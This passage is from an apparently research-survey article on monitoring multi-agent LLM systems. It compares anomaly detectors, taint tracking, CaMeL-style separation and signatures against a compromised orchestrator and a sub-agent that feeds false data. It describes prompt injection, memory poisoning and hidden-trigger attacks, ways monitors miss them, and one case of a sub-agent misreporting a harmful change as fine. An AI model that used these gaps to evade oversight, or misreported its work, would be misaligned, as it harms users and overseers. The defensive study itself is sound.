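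In MAStitch, a local analyser reads one agent's part of the log at a time. It writes a summary, lists any problems and scores the severity of any deviations from 0 to 100. A global analyser then reads these findings together and estimates how likely the whole system is to have been compromised. MAStitch raises an alarm if any local score or the global estimate reaches its threshold, so it can respond to one serious deviation or to several small ones that form a pattern. It needs no training, although the researchers used labelled examples to choose the thresholds.

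MAStitch was tested on applications that included a trip planner, a game builder and a team of property agents. Each test set had 200 logs, half of them anomalous. The table gives F1 scores for four applications whose agents ran on GPT-4o mini. The single judge is a language model that assesses the log without MAStitch's two stages, and LumiMAS is a detector trained on the applications' logs.

| Threat | MAStitch | Single judge | LumiMAS |
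|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation in an agent's input | 0.826 | 0.911 | 0.830 |
| Resource exhaustion | 0.947 | 0.228 | 0.881 |
| Hidden trigger | 0.920 | 0.490 | 0.573 |
| Instructions hidden in web content | 0.966 | 0.730 | 0.970 |
| Insecure code | 0.798 | 0.439 | 0.604 |
| False information in a database | 0.941 | 0.966 | 0.561 |

MAStitch had the best average F1, at 0.900, with an average false-positive rate of 0.078. But the single judge did better on misinformation and on false information in a database, the two threats most like attack B. For misinformation, the judge caught 92% of anomalous logs, compared with 71% for MAStitch. Part of the reason may be MAStitch's stricter threshold, since it flagged 1% of clean logs and the judge flagged 10%.

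Both analysers can search the internet, and removing that tool lowered MAStitch's average F1 to 0.833. A search can help expose a false public fact but won't reveal a supplier's private account number. The supplier-record agent in attack B calls the right tool and returns the right kind of answer, so comparing its behaviour with its configuration gives the local analyser no grounds to flag it.

MAStitch took between 11 and 15 seconds per log and processed up to about 76,000 tokens. The single judge usually took about 7 seconds and processed about 4,500 tokens. Vaknin and colleagues also warn that the analysers can hallucinate and that an attacker can influence them.

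### Reading activations instead of text

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents AcMAS, a detector that examines the model's internal activations to try to detect information missing from a compromised agent's messages.

AcMAS takes the activations from the model's final layer at the last token of the agent's reply. These form a long list of numbers, h, which depends on everything the model has read and written up to that point. AcMAS divides h by its length so that only its direction matters, then averages the results from clean runs to get a prototype, μ. An agent's score is

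δ = 1 − (h / ‖h‖) · μ

The dot denotes the dot product, which is larger when the two lists point in similar directions. A low score therefore means the agent's activations resemble those from clean runs. In the main experiments, AcMAS raised an alarm when δ exceeded 0.12, a threshold the researchers chose using labelled examples of clean and compromised agents.

The experiments covered synchronous and asynchronous systems. In a synchronous system, all the agents respond in coordinated rounds, and AcMAS updates its prototype after each round using the agents it judged normal. In an asynchronous system, each agent acts when it has a task and the information it needs, and AcMAS keeps the prototype fixed. The invoice system is closer to the asynchronous kind, because the risk agent has nothing to do until the orchestrator sends it a supplier and an account.

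The false inputs had the same format and style as ordinary ones so that the attacks would be subtle. All the agents in the comparison below ran on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The table gives F1 scores.

| Method | Common-sense questions, synchronous | Common-sense questions, asynchronous | Maths, synchronous | Maths, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
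| BlindGuard | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The graph methods are designed for regular rounds of communication. When rounds are irregular, some agents reply several times, others stay silent, and messages arrive late, so the graph no longer resembles the ones used in training. AcMAS scores each agent separately and doesn't need the graph.

AcMAS averaged an F1 of about 0.93 across all five attack scenarios in asynchronous systems. The paper's abstract reports 0.38 for the graph-based methods compared with it, but G-Safeguard's five detailed scores average about 0.43, which is still far below AcMAS's score. XG-Guard and INFA-Guard weren't in the comparison, so it doesn't show how they would perform against the same attacks.

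To record activations, the company has to run the model itself, which requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The company therefore can't use AcMAS on the currency converter. AcMAS also needs a separate prototype for each type of model, because different models represent information differently. Xu and colleagues tested only systems in which every agent used the same model.

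The prototype must also suit the task. With a prototype built from common-sense questions, AcMAS flagged every clean agent in a tool-use task. Adding 100 clean examples of the new task to the original 100 made no difference, but adding 300 lowered the false-positive rate to 0.07. A prototype built only from examples of the new task would need just 50 to 100 of them, according to the paper. The invoice company would probably do best with a separate prototype for each agent's job.

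It's less clear what AcMAS is detecting. In the paper's example of memory poisoning, the compromised agent receives false background information, but its standing instructions also differ from the honest agents' and tell it to persuade them. The activations could reflect the different instructions more than the false information. If the register lookup returned 2094 to an honest supplier-record agent, the agent's instructions would be unchanged. A high F1 in these tests is therefore limited evidence that AcMAS would catch that version of attack B.

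### When the compromised agent isn't the odd one out

A detector that compares agents within a run relies on most of them being honest and on honest agents resembling one another. Pan and colleagues explicitly state the assumption that most agents are honest. Whether honest agents resemble one another depends on how the company divides the work.

The agents are hard to compare because they do different jobs. The invoice reader returns a supplier and an amount, while the risk agent returns a rating, so their average doesn't describe what a normal agent would write. The orchestrator might look like the outlier in every run, because it writes instructions and the others write results. If it skips the supplier check in attack A, there is no second orchestrator to compare it with.

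Comparing the supplier-record agent with its own earlier replies would remove the differences between jobs, but attack B would still be hard to catch. "Supplier active, account ending 2094" differs from the correct reply by four digits, so the embeddings of the two replies would probably be very close. Word-level scores wouldn't help much either, since account numbers vary between suppliers.

An agent can differ from the others because it has information they lack. Suppose the risk agent finds a fraud complaint about a supplier that every other agent treats as normal. Its warning would be the most unusual message in the run and the most useful. A defence that removed the outlier would block the only agent that had found the complaint.

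Removing a specialist agent can harm the system even when the monitor has correctly identified it as compromised. Xu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent identifies an author, another retrieves the author's birthplace and a third names the country. A false memory causes the second agent to report the wrong birthplace. If the monitor removes that agent, the third has no birthplace to work from. In the paper's tests, five specialised agents answered questions that require several steps of reasoning. Removing suspected agents with G-Safeguard reduced the share of tasks completed from 96% to 68%.

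AcMAS instead shifts a suspected agent's activations towards the clean prototype and has the agent reply again, which kept completion at 96%. In the birthplace example, the corrected agent gives the right answer, possibly because the model learned the fact in training. Northgate's account number is unlikely to be in any model's training data, so the company would still have to look it up.

**Several agents misled in the same way.** Suppose the compromised agent in the earlier four-agent example persuades honest agents 2 and 3, whose next replies move to (6, 5) and (5, 6), shifting the average to (4.5, 4.5). The compromised agent's score falls from 4.95 to 2.12, and honest agent 1, which hasn't changed its answer, now scores 4.95. A detector that removes the agent with the highest score would remove the only one that is still right.

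Agents that share a corrupt register, like the voters in the earlier example, can agree on a wrong answer without any of them persuading the others. An agent with access to the bank's records would then be the outlier.

A prototype from earlier clean runs is less vulnerable to this problem, because a compromised majority in the current run can't change it. AcMAS kept its F1 above 0.90 with up to half the agents compromised, but its performance declined beyond that. The version that updates its prototype during a run can include compromised agents in the prototype if it mistakes them for normal ones.

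### How closely the tests resemble an orchestrator's work

XG-Guard, GUARDIAN and INFA-Guard were tested mainly on agents that answer the same question and read one another's replies. Pan and colleagues also tested a star layout, which has the same shape as an orchestrator with sub-agents, and XG-Guard's AUROC there was between 0.911 and 0.991. But the layout only determines which agents read each other's messages. All the agents still received the same query, whereas an orchestrator gives each sub-agent a different part of the task.

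These results are therefore most relevant to parts of a system where several agents do the same job. If the company asked three risk agents to assess each supplier separately, it could compare their ratings, and an outlier would be worth investigating. The results apply much less to a lone supplier-record agent.

MAStitch's applications and AcMAS's five-specialist test are closer to ordinary orchestrated work. AcMAS scored an F1 of 0.94 in the synchronous version of that test and 0.93 in the asynchronous one, which suggests that an activation-based detector can work even when the agents have different specialisms. But the attack put false information in the compromised agents' memory, so the test doesn't cover a false reply from an outside tool. A better test for the invoice company would leave every agent's instructions and memory unchanged and alter only the account number that the register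 returns.

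## Does it help to track where data came from?

Comparing agents reveals little when each has a different job. A company can instead record where each value came from and restrict what untrusted sources can influence. This helps against outsiders who plant text in invoices or emails. But data from an untrusted source can be true, and an agent the company trusts can return false data, as in attack B.

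The standard technique, taint tracking, comes from conventional software security. It marks data from chosen sources and follows the mark through a program until the data reaches a sensitive action, such as a payment. Security researchers call marked data "tainted" whether or not it is false, so the word has a different meaning here than in attack B.

### Integrity labels

An integrity label records whether an untrusted source could have influenced a value. The simplest scheme has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. When software combines two values, the result gets the less trusted label:

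T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

This combining operation is called a join (⊔). A more detailed scheme labels each value with the set of everyone who could have written it, and the join of two labels is their union.

Just before a sensitive action, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. A strict policy for payments requires the label T on the decision to pay and on every detail of the payment. Persuasive wording can't affect this check, because the software never reads the text.

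Labels can also protect secrets by listing who may read each value. A value that combines two others keeps only the readers permitted for both. If the converter isn't a permitted reader of domestic invoices, the policy blocks the detour in attack A.

### One invoice through FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a planner for a single agent with these labels built in. A planner is the software that decides when to query the model and when to call a tool. An orchestrator that calls its sub-agents as tools could use the same design.

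Suppose a user asks the orchestrator to pay Northgate's invoice 1187, which arrived by email. The user's request is labeled T and the email is labeled U. A basic planner adds everything it receives to the model's conversation, and the conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything in it.

| Step | Event | Label of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for the payment | T |
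| 2 | The orchestrator reads the supplier's email | U |
| 3 | The register returns the account ending 7731 | U |
| 4 | The orchestrator proposes paying £4,200 to that account | U, so the policy blocks the payment |

The register is a trusted source, but its reply also gets the label U because the request came from a conversation that already contained the email. The blocked payment was correct, but the software can determine only that an outsider could have influenced it.

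FIDES reduces the problem by hiding untrusted results. It stores the email in memory and shows the model only a variable name, so the conversation keeps the label T. The user specified Northgate, so the orchestrator can look up the supplier's account number without using anything from the email, and that number also gets the label T. To find the amount, the orchestrator passes the variable to a second language model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, which inherits the label U from the email.

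The proposed payment now has a trusted decision, a trusted account and an untrusted amount. The strict policy still blocks it. The company could write a looser policy that accepts an untrusted amount below some limit but always requires a trusted account. If the email asked for payment to a new account, that policy would block the payment whether the email was fraudulent or a real notice that Northgate had changed banks.

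The policy that Costa and colleagues tested for money transfers is looser still. It checks the label on the decision to make a transfer, but not the labels on details such as the account number. An email therefore couldn't make the agent start a transfer the user hadn't asked for, but a payment the user had requested could go to an account number taken from the email.

FIDES's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated workplaces. By their own count, no attack succeeded when the policies were active, while 152 succeeded against the basic planner without policies. The count leaves out attacks that changed only the wording of an answer, which FIDES doesn't try to prevent, and that is a large exclusion for a company worried about false results.

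The policies also stopped a lot of legitimate work. With GPT-4o, the basic planner completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without policies and 37.5% with them, while FIDES completed 52.5% with them. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a file and follow what it says, as paying an invoice does. Switching to o1, a stronger model at the time, raised FIDES's score from 41% to 68% on travel tasks but only from 52.5% to 56.2% on banking tasks. This suggests that the main obstacle in banking was the policy, which a better model wouldn't remove.

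### Why labels spread

A single untrusted input makes a result untrusted, no matter how many trusted inputs are added. Suppose each input has a 10% chance of being untrusted, independently of the others. A result based on *n* inputs then has a 0.9ⁿ chance of keeping the label T (trusted), which is about 35% for 10 inputs and 12% for 20.

Language models make this worse because FIDES can't determine which parts of a conversation the model used, so it gives the model's output the join of all their labels. Labels also persist in storage. If the orchestrator updates the supplier register after reading an untrusted email, the updated entry gets the label U, and so does every later payment that relies on it.

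*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes "label explosion", in which labels become so broad that tracking them serves no purpose. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that cautious labelling can make agents unusable unless there are safe, automatic rules for relaxing labels.

One such rule limits how much information an answer can contain. A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. FIDES's design lets a policy accept an untrusted yes or no while rejecting untrusted free text, although the version tested on AgentDojo didn't include this feature. With it, the orchestrator could ask whether an invoice is in a foreign currency, but a dishonest supplier could still manipulate the answer to send a domestic invoice to the converter.

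Another approach is to estimate which inputs the model used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by examining attention, the mechanism that moves information between parts of a text in a language model. A model can read an input without using it, so Sightline learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate use. It then uses conformal prediction to set a threshold that meets a chosen error rate. When set to miss about 1% of the inputs that affected the output, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model.

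This gain is smaller than it may seem, because only 12% to 14% of inputs had no effect on the output in the software that Xu, Li and colleagues examined. Sightline would therefore remove labels from roughly 5% to 9% of all inputs. In a separate test on an agent, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through. As with risk ratings, the 1% figure may not hold during an attack.

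*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels, which would record how much of an output came from each source. But a small influence can be decisive. Xu, Li and colleagues prove that an input the model barely attends to can still determine its output.

A company can also raise the trust label on data after checking it. Costa and colleagues mention doing this for a document that passes a detector for hidden instructions, but they warn that relying on fallible detectors can weaken the guarantee. Passing such a detector is also a poor reason to trust an account number, since a false number contains no instructions.

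### Separating control from data

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that the planning model sees only trusted information, such as the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values to the program, but it can't call tools. A simplified program for Northgate's invoice might be:

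```
invoice  = read_invoice(1187)
amount   = quarantined_model("total", invoice)
currency = quarantined_model("currency", invoice)
if currency != "GBP":
    amount = convert(amount, currency)
account  = look_up_supplier("Northgate")
if assess_risk("Northgate", amount, account) == "low":
    pay(amount, account)
```

The planning model writes the program before the system opens the invoice, so text hidden in the invoice can't remove the supplier check or add a new recipient. It can still affect which existing branch runs. If the invoice falsely gives its currency as euros, the program will call the converter.

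CaMeL also attaches a capability to each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a capability records the value's sources and who may read it, and a policy uses this record to allow or deny each tool call. As with FIDES, a policy protects only the details it checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the example of a CaMeL-style program that takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address kept its untrusted label, but the policy checked only the subject and body of the outgoing message, so it allowed the call.

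The design assumes that the planning model receives trustworthy instructions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt among the design's gaps. If an attacker had altered the orchestrator's instructions, the orchestrator could write a program with no supplier check, and separating control from data would not prevent that. CaMeL also needs a custom interpreter and a limited form of Python in which programs can't define their own functions, according to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026).

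The labels can also disappear when one agent writes to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents running on GPT-5.2, each with its own CaMeL protection. A database agent retrieved text that contained an outsider's instruction, and the orchestrator summarised that text in its request to a notification agent. All three agents followed CaMeL's rules, but the notification agent treated the whole request as trusted and added an unauthorised step to its plan.

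Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so the values never reach the receiving agent's planning model. In an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Separate protection leaves a gap where agents exchange data, but the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited it. Multi-CaMeL also lowered task completion, though only modestly with the strongest models.

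### Reconstructing influence after a run

In an ordinary program, each operation names the values it uses, so software can follow them exactly. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, identify three ways in which a language model breaks this link. In the invoice system, they might look like this:

- The invoice reader paraphrases a supplier's note, so none of the original wording remains.
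- A line in an invoice claims that the risk check is complete, and the orchestrator skips the risk agent. The line influences the route, but none of its content appears in the payment.
- The orchestrator saves a summary of an email and uses it for another invoice a month later.

Their system, NeuroTaint, looks for all three kinds of influence in a finished trace. During the run, it builds a graph of tool calls and memory operations and saves labels alongside stored data, so it can reconnect a value to its source in a later session. For each sensitive action, it then checks whether content from an untrusted source appears in the details of the action. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning. The wording test calculates

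overlap = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the shorter text

where a common subsequence is a series of items that appear in the same order in both texts, possibly with gaps. The test counts an overlap of 0.15 or more as evidence. The meaning test compares embeddings, first for the whole source and then for smaller sections, because one planted sentence has little effect on the embedding of a long page.

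If all of these tests find nothing, a language model compares the real history with a version in which neutral text replaces the source, and predicts whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If it predicts that the agent would not have, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision. This prediction can be wrong, and NeuroTaint does not rerun the agent to check it.

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a test set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, an untrusted source was meant to influence a sensitive action. NeuroTaint caught 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200, for an F1 of 0.928. Their comparison system, based on FIDES, scored 0.522. The table gives the number of alarms for selected scenario types.

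| Type of scenario | Should raise an alarm? | NeuroTaint | FIDES-based system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase over several steps | Yes | 35 of 42 | 31 of 42 |
| Influence on a choice without copying | Yes | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Reuse in another session or by another agent | Yes | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Source and action present, but no influence | No | 1 of 140 | 94 of 140 |
| Source and action on the same topic, but no influence | No | 14 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

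NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the action merely shared a topic. That is a small sample, but the scenarios resemble ordinary work in the invoice system, where every step concerns the same supplier and amount. If Northgate's invoice and the register both contained the number 7731, NeuroTaint might attribute the payment details to the invoice even though the orchestrator had taken them from the register.

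The comparison may also understate how well FIDES works. FIDES is designed to block actions during a run. The version in this test raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses.

The agents in the main test ran on GPT-4.1 mini, partly because stronger models may refuse a suspicious action before there is anything to trace. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's true-positive rate fell from 0.935 to 0.547. TaintBench labels a scenario as positive based on its design, even if the model resists the attack, so the drop includes both influence that NeuroTaint missed and attacks that failed.

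An audit added an average of 0.25 seconds to each unit of execution, and each query to the judge used an average of 457 tokens. This overhead is low enough for routine use, but the audit happens after the run, so it can't stop a payment.

A second language model can check the alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flagged scenarios and decided which actions a security filter should block, it removed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 correct ones. The researchers had told the reviewer to treat artificial test markers as dangerous, so real cases would probably be harder to judge.

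### Signed messages and provenance records

A digital signature on a message, like one on an Agent Card, shows who sent it and that nobody changed it. The supplier-record agent computes the signature from its message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes 7731 to 2094 in transit, the check fails. The signed text should also include the invoice number and the time, because otherwise someone could reuse an old reply after Northgate had changed banks.

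Signatures are useful against a compromised orchestrator. The payment agent normally receives the account number from the orchestrator and can't verify that it came from the supplier-record agent. If the payment agent requires a signed reply from that agent for invoice 1187, the orchestrator can't skip the supplier check and insert its own number.

Investigators also need to know whether anyone has altered the execution trace. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, for example by including in each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signatures or tamper-evidence in the published descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed. Without such protection, a trace is only as trustworthy as whoever stores it, which is a serious weakness if the orchestrator writes its own record.

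Even in an unaltered log, some entries are more reliable than others. Wang and colleagues distinguish between what the software recorded directly, what was inferred later, and what an agent reported about itself. A gateway's record of a register lookup is direct evidence that the lookup happened. NeuroTaint's finding that an email influenced a payment is an inference. The supplier-record agent's statement that it consulted the register is a self-report, the weakest evidence of the three.

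### A trusted source can be wrong

Wang and colleagues also distinguish influence from support. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it, and a value can be wrong even when there is a complete record of how it was produced. The table applies this distinction to the invoice system, on the assumption that all agents sign their messages and that the company trusts its own agents and register but no outside source.

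| Event | Is the value true? | Signature | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes 7731 to 2094 in transit | No | Invalid | T |
| The compromised supplier-record agent sends 2094 | No | Valid | T |
| The register is wrong, and an honest agent sends 2094 | No | Valid | T |
| A forged email gives 2094 as Northgate's account | No | None | U |
| Northgate's own unsigned email gives its new account | Yes | None | U |
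| The converter returns the correct rate | Yes | Valid | U |

A strict policy would block payments that used the converter's correct rate or Northgate's real new account. It would allow a payment to 2094 if the supplier-record agent provided that number, even if the agent was compromised or the register was wrong. The signature would be valid in both cases.

The company could stop trusting the supplier-record agent and label all its replies U. Every payment would then have to wait until someone had grounds to raise the label. Confirmation from an independent record, such as the bank's, would be good grounds for an account number, but that check would expose 2094 even without labels.

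## Which attack is harder to detect?

The usual argument is that tainted data is harder to detect than anomalous routing. A company can list the hand-offs it permits, so a monitor can check each one against the list without any information about Northgate. But the monitor can't detect a false account number unless it has access to the correct one.

The argument holds for the simplest form of each attack in the invoice system. One rule catches every payment made without a supplier check, while only a comparison with the register or an outside record can catch the account ending in 2094. The argument fits other forms less well, because a detour to the converter uses only permitted hand-offs, and software can check a currency conversion by repeating the multiplication.

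### Evidence from tool calls

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, May 2026) tested how well a monitor can detect attacks by examining an agent's tool calls. The calls followed the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The study did not cover hand-offs between agents, so it applies most directly to an orchestrator that calls its sub-agents as tools.

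The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 clean sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks such as managing calendars and files. The attacker changed what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. Zavrak gave the detectors two kinds of information:

- **Metadata:** the name of each tool, a short code calculated from the input, and the length of the reply.
- **Content:** embeddings of each tool's input and reply.

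The main detectors represented a session as a graph. Each tool call was a node, and edges joined consecutive calls and calls that appeared to share data.

Zavrak trained the detectors on 70% of the tasks, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 20%. No task appeared in more than one group. For comparison, Zavrak also split the sessions at random, so the same task could appear in both training and testing. The table gives the AUROC for one type of graph network.

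| Information | Split by task | Random split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 | 25.8 points |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 | 10.1 points |

Different tasks use different tools. With a random split, the detector could learn which tools belong to which task and do well without learning what an attack looks like. A company that tested a monitor this way could expect it to do much worse when its agents took on a new kind of work.

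The best graph network reached 0.917 with content. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.975 on pooled embeddings without using the graph. The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly left the choice and order of tools unchanged, so the low metadata score is little evidence of how well a route monitor could detect a skipped supplier check.

Zavrak also reports how many attacks the best graph network caught for each kind of manipulation. The counts below follow from the reported rates.

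| What the attacker changed | Sessions caught | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 458 of 527 | 0.869 |
| Outputs only | 63 of 77 | 0.818 |
| Inputs only | 21 of 57 | 0.368 |

These figures come from a single training run, but false results were much easier to detect than altered requests (last two rows). This seems to contradict the usual argument. However, altering a request is closer to having the orchestrator send the risk agent incomplete instructions along a normal route than to sending a message to the wrong recipient.

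Zavrak's explanation is that replacing one value in a request, such as a file path, changes its embedding very little. Attack B also replaces one value, but in a reply, so the 0.818 rate for outputs is probably too high for it. Some falsified outputs are much more obvious than others. Kavathekar and colleagues similarly note that nonsensical output from compromised agents is easier to detect than persuasion.

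The content scores also warrant caution. All the attacked sessions came from one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the clean ones came from eight, so the detector may have partly learned that model's style. On ATBench, a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was only 0.784.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) show in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that a high content score can be misleading. Their word-frequency detector had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic traces, but only 0.520 when they applied it to AgentDojo. It had learned the wording of AgentDrift's templates. For instance, "2026" appeared in 74% of the clean training traces and 5% of the attacked ones.

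### Both problems in front of one detector

No published experiment appears to have tested a compromised orchestrator and a compromised sub-agent against the same detector and reported detection and false-positive rates for each. Any ranking of the two attacks is therefore indirect.

A few experiments come close to comparing the two attacks. Liu and colleagues found that TraceAegis detected both new sequences and wrong content in a single agent's tool calls, but neither was consistently harder to detect. Wrong content was easier to catch than new sequences in the clinic and harder in purchasing.

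*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies a system with no orchestrator, in which each agent does part of a task and chooses which agent should continue. The attacks included returning false results and always passing work to the least capable agent. An auditor that combined signature checks with a language model identified the responsible agent in 98% of attacks. That figure pools very different attacks, including attempts to waste resources or steal private data. The language model was also told in advance that an attack had occurred, so it only had to choose the culprit. The result therefore doesn't show how often it would accuse an honest agent after a run with no attack.

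The closest comparison, *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers faults without an attacker. It introduced AgentChaosBench, which has 275 traces from five multi-agent applications, including one that writes database queries and one that assesses job candidates. The researchers deliberately caused ten types of fault, then removed every label that would reveal them. A language model read each trace and ranked the most likely explanations, including that nothing had gone wrong.

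The table shows how often the model's top three choices included the correct fault, and the last row shows how often it recognised a clean run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the strongest of the five models tested, and Qwen3-14B was the largest one the researchers ran themselves.

| Fault | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Task sent to the wrong agent | 10 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Call sent to the wrong tool | 3 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
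| Tool reply corrupted | 4 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Safety check falsely reports a pass | 1 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Clean run | 22 of 25 | 24 of 25 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised more tasks sent to the wrong agent than corrupted replies, as the usual argument predicts. But with only 25 cases of each, the difference could easily be chance, and Qwen3-14B did not show the same pattern. Both models did poorly on all four faults. Picking three of the eleven possible answers at random would include the right one in about 7 of 25 cases, and only one of the eight results (two models on four faults) beats that.

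The researchers then gave three of the Qwen models a clean trace of the same task for comparison. This helped some of them recognise routing faults but reduced their recognition of corrupted replies by 5 to 15 percentage points. It didn't help with false passes either. Language models apparently find it easier to use a clean trace to see where a task should have gone than to see which of two plausible replies is correct.

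This partly supports the usual argument, though the weakness may be in the language models more than in the evidence. Ordinary software could have found the difference by comparing the two replies, and the researchers used such a comparison to confirm that each fault had occurred. They left testing a rule-based detector for later work. But the invoice company couldn't make the same comparison, because it wouldn't have a clean run of the invoice it was checking.

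Tainted data is probably harder to detect than anomalous routing in a system like the invoice company's, where the procedure is settled and many results depend on private facts. This is mostly because the company can write down the right procedure in advance. The detection rates measured so far do little to confirm or refute this conclusion.

### When misrouting is harder to detect

**The orchestrator plans freely.** An orchestrator making ten calls to five sub-agents has 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) possible sequences. If it handles a different kind of task each time, many of those sequences may be acceptable, and nobody can list them. A monitor then has to work out what the task required, which can be as hard as working out whether a result is true.

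Learned routes also become less useful when the agents or tools change. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, then hid tool names during testing to imitate tools that were absent from the training data. One detector used the sequence of tool calls along with general features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of steps. Its AUROC fell from 0.936 with every name visible to 0.674 with none. A simpler detector that used only the general features stayed at 0.830.

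Once about half of the calls used unfamiliar tools, the detectors that relied on tool names no longer clearly outperformed the simpler ones. Hiding some names during training raised the sequence detector's score to 0.794 when tested with no visible names. A company that often adds new sub-agents should therefore test its monitor on agents that weren't in the training data.

**An attack can change the instructions without changing the route.** If the orchestrator tells the risk agent to skip part of its usual check, the list of hand-offs still looks normal. Zavrak's low detection rate for altered inputs suggests that small changes of this kind can be very hard to catch from embeddings. A correct result doesn't rule out misrouting either, since Zhang and colleagues found that redirected tasks often still succeeded.

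**Software can easily check some results**, such as the converter's arithmetic or Northgate's entry in a reliable register. Mao and colleagues describe a run in which the orchestrator asked a sub-agent to verify a change to a file. The sub-agent gave every user full access to a different file and reported that everything was fine. The orchestrator accepted the report, although reading that file's permissions would have exposed the change. A false result like this is easier to catch than an unnecessary request for advice from the converter, provided someone knows to check the other file.

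In all three cases, which attack is harder to detect depends on whether the monitor has a reliable reference to compare against. A compulsory supplier check and a simple multiplication both provide one, but a freely planned route and a risk rating don't, so the monitor has to rely on judgement.

### Difficulty and damage

An attack that is easier to detect can still be the more dangerous one. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of routing attacks and 60% of false results. If a missed routing attack affects 20 payments and a missed false result affects one, the expected number of affected payments is

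routing: 0.05 × 20 = 1

false result: 0.40 × 1 = 0.4

These numbers are invented, but an orchestrator does have unusual reach because it decides what every later agent will do. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this reach in a system with a planner, which acts as the orchestrator, and an executor, which carries out the planner's instructions. The researchers inserted malicious instructions at different points and counted how often the system performed the harmful action.

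| Where the attack entered | GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's initial input | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Planner's message to the executor | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| Executor's reply to the planner | 76.1% | 77.9% |

Attacks on the planner's input succeeded most often with both sets of models. Dong and colleagues think this is because a misled planner divides up the whole task wrongly, while a misled executor usually spoils only its own part. When they altered an agent's standing instructions, attacks on the GPT models succeeded 84.4% of the time against the planner and 70.9% against the executor. With Gemini, the rate was about 85% for both. Attacks through the executor's reply were also effective, so a company can't protect the orchestrator just by securing that agent's instructions and inputs.

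An agent that combines other agents' results has similar power. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) tested 159 harmful requests on a system in which several analyst agents reported to an agent that combined their work. The system complied with 19.5% of the requests when no agent was compromised. Compromising one analyst raised this to 27.0%, and compromising the combining agent raised it to 52.8%. An orchestrator normally both plans the work and combines the results.

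### How far a false result spreads

A sub-agent can also cause damage well beyond its own task. *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors spread through a financial system with seven specialist agents, including agents for risk, fraud and customer service. A router passed requests to the specialists, and a final decision stage could approve or reject actions such as transfers.

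The researchers ran each request twice from the same starting database, once normally and once with an attack. They scored how far each agent's behaviour differed between the two runs by averaging three assessments, one by fixed rules and two by AI. The rules compared the numbers, wording, accounts and decisions in the agent's output.

Local harm is the total score of the agents the attacker targeted, and global harm is the total for every agent in the run. Harm amplification is the ratio between them:

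harm amplification = global harm / local harm

For example, if a compromised risk agent scores 0.2 and the other agents score 0.6 in total, global harm is 0.8 and amplification is 4. If the error doesn't spread, amplification is 1.

The table gives the average results for four kinds of attack. Impact measures how badly the attacked run went, from 0 to 1. An attack counts as successful if the manipulation occurred, the system completed the request and no defence blocked it, so the final decision may still be correct after a successful attack.

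| Attack | Amplification | Impact | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
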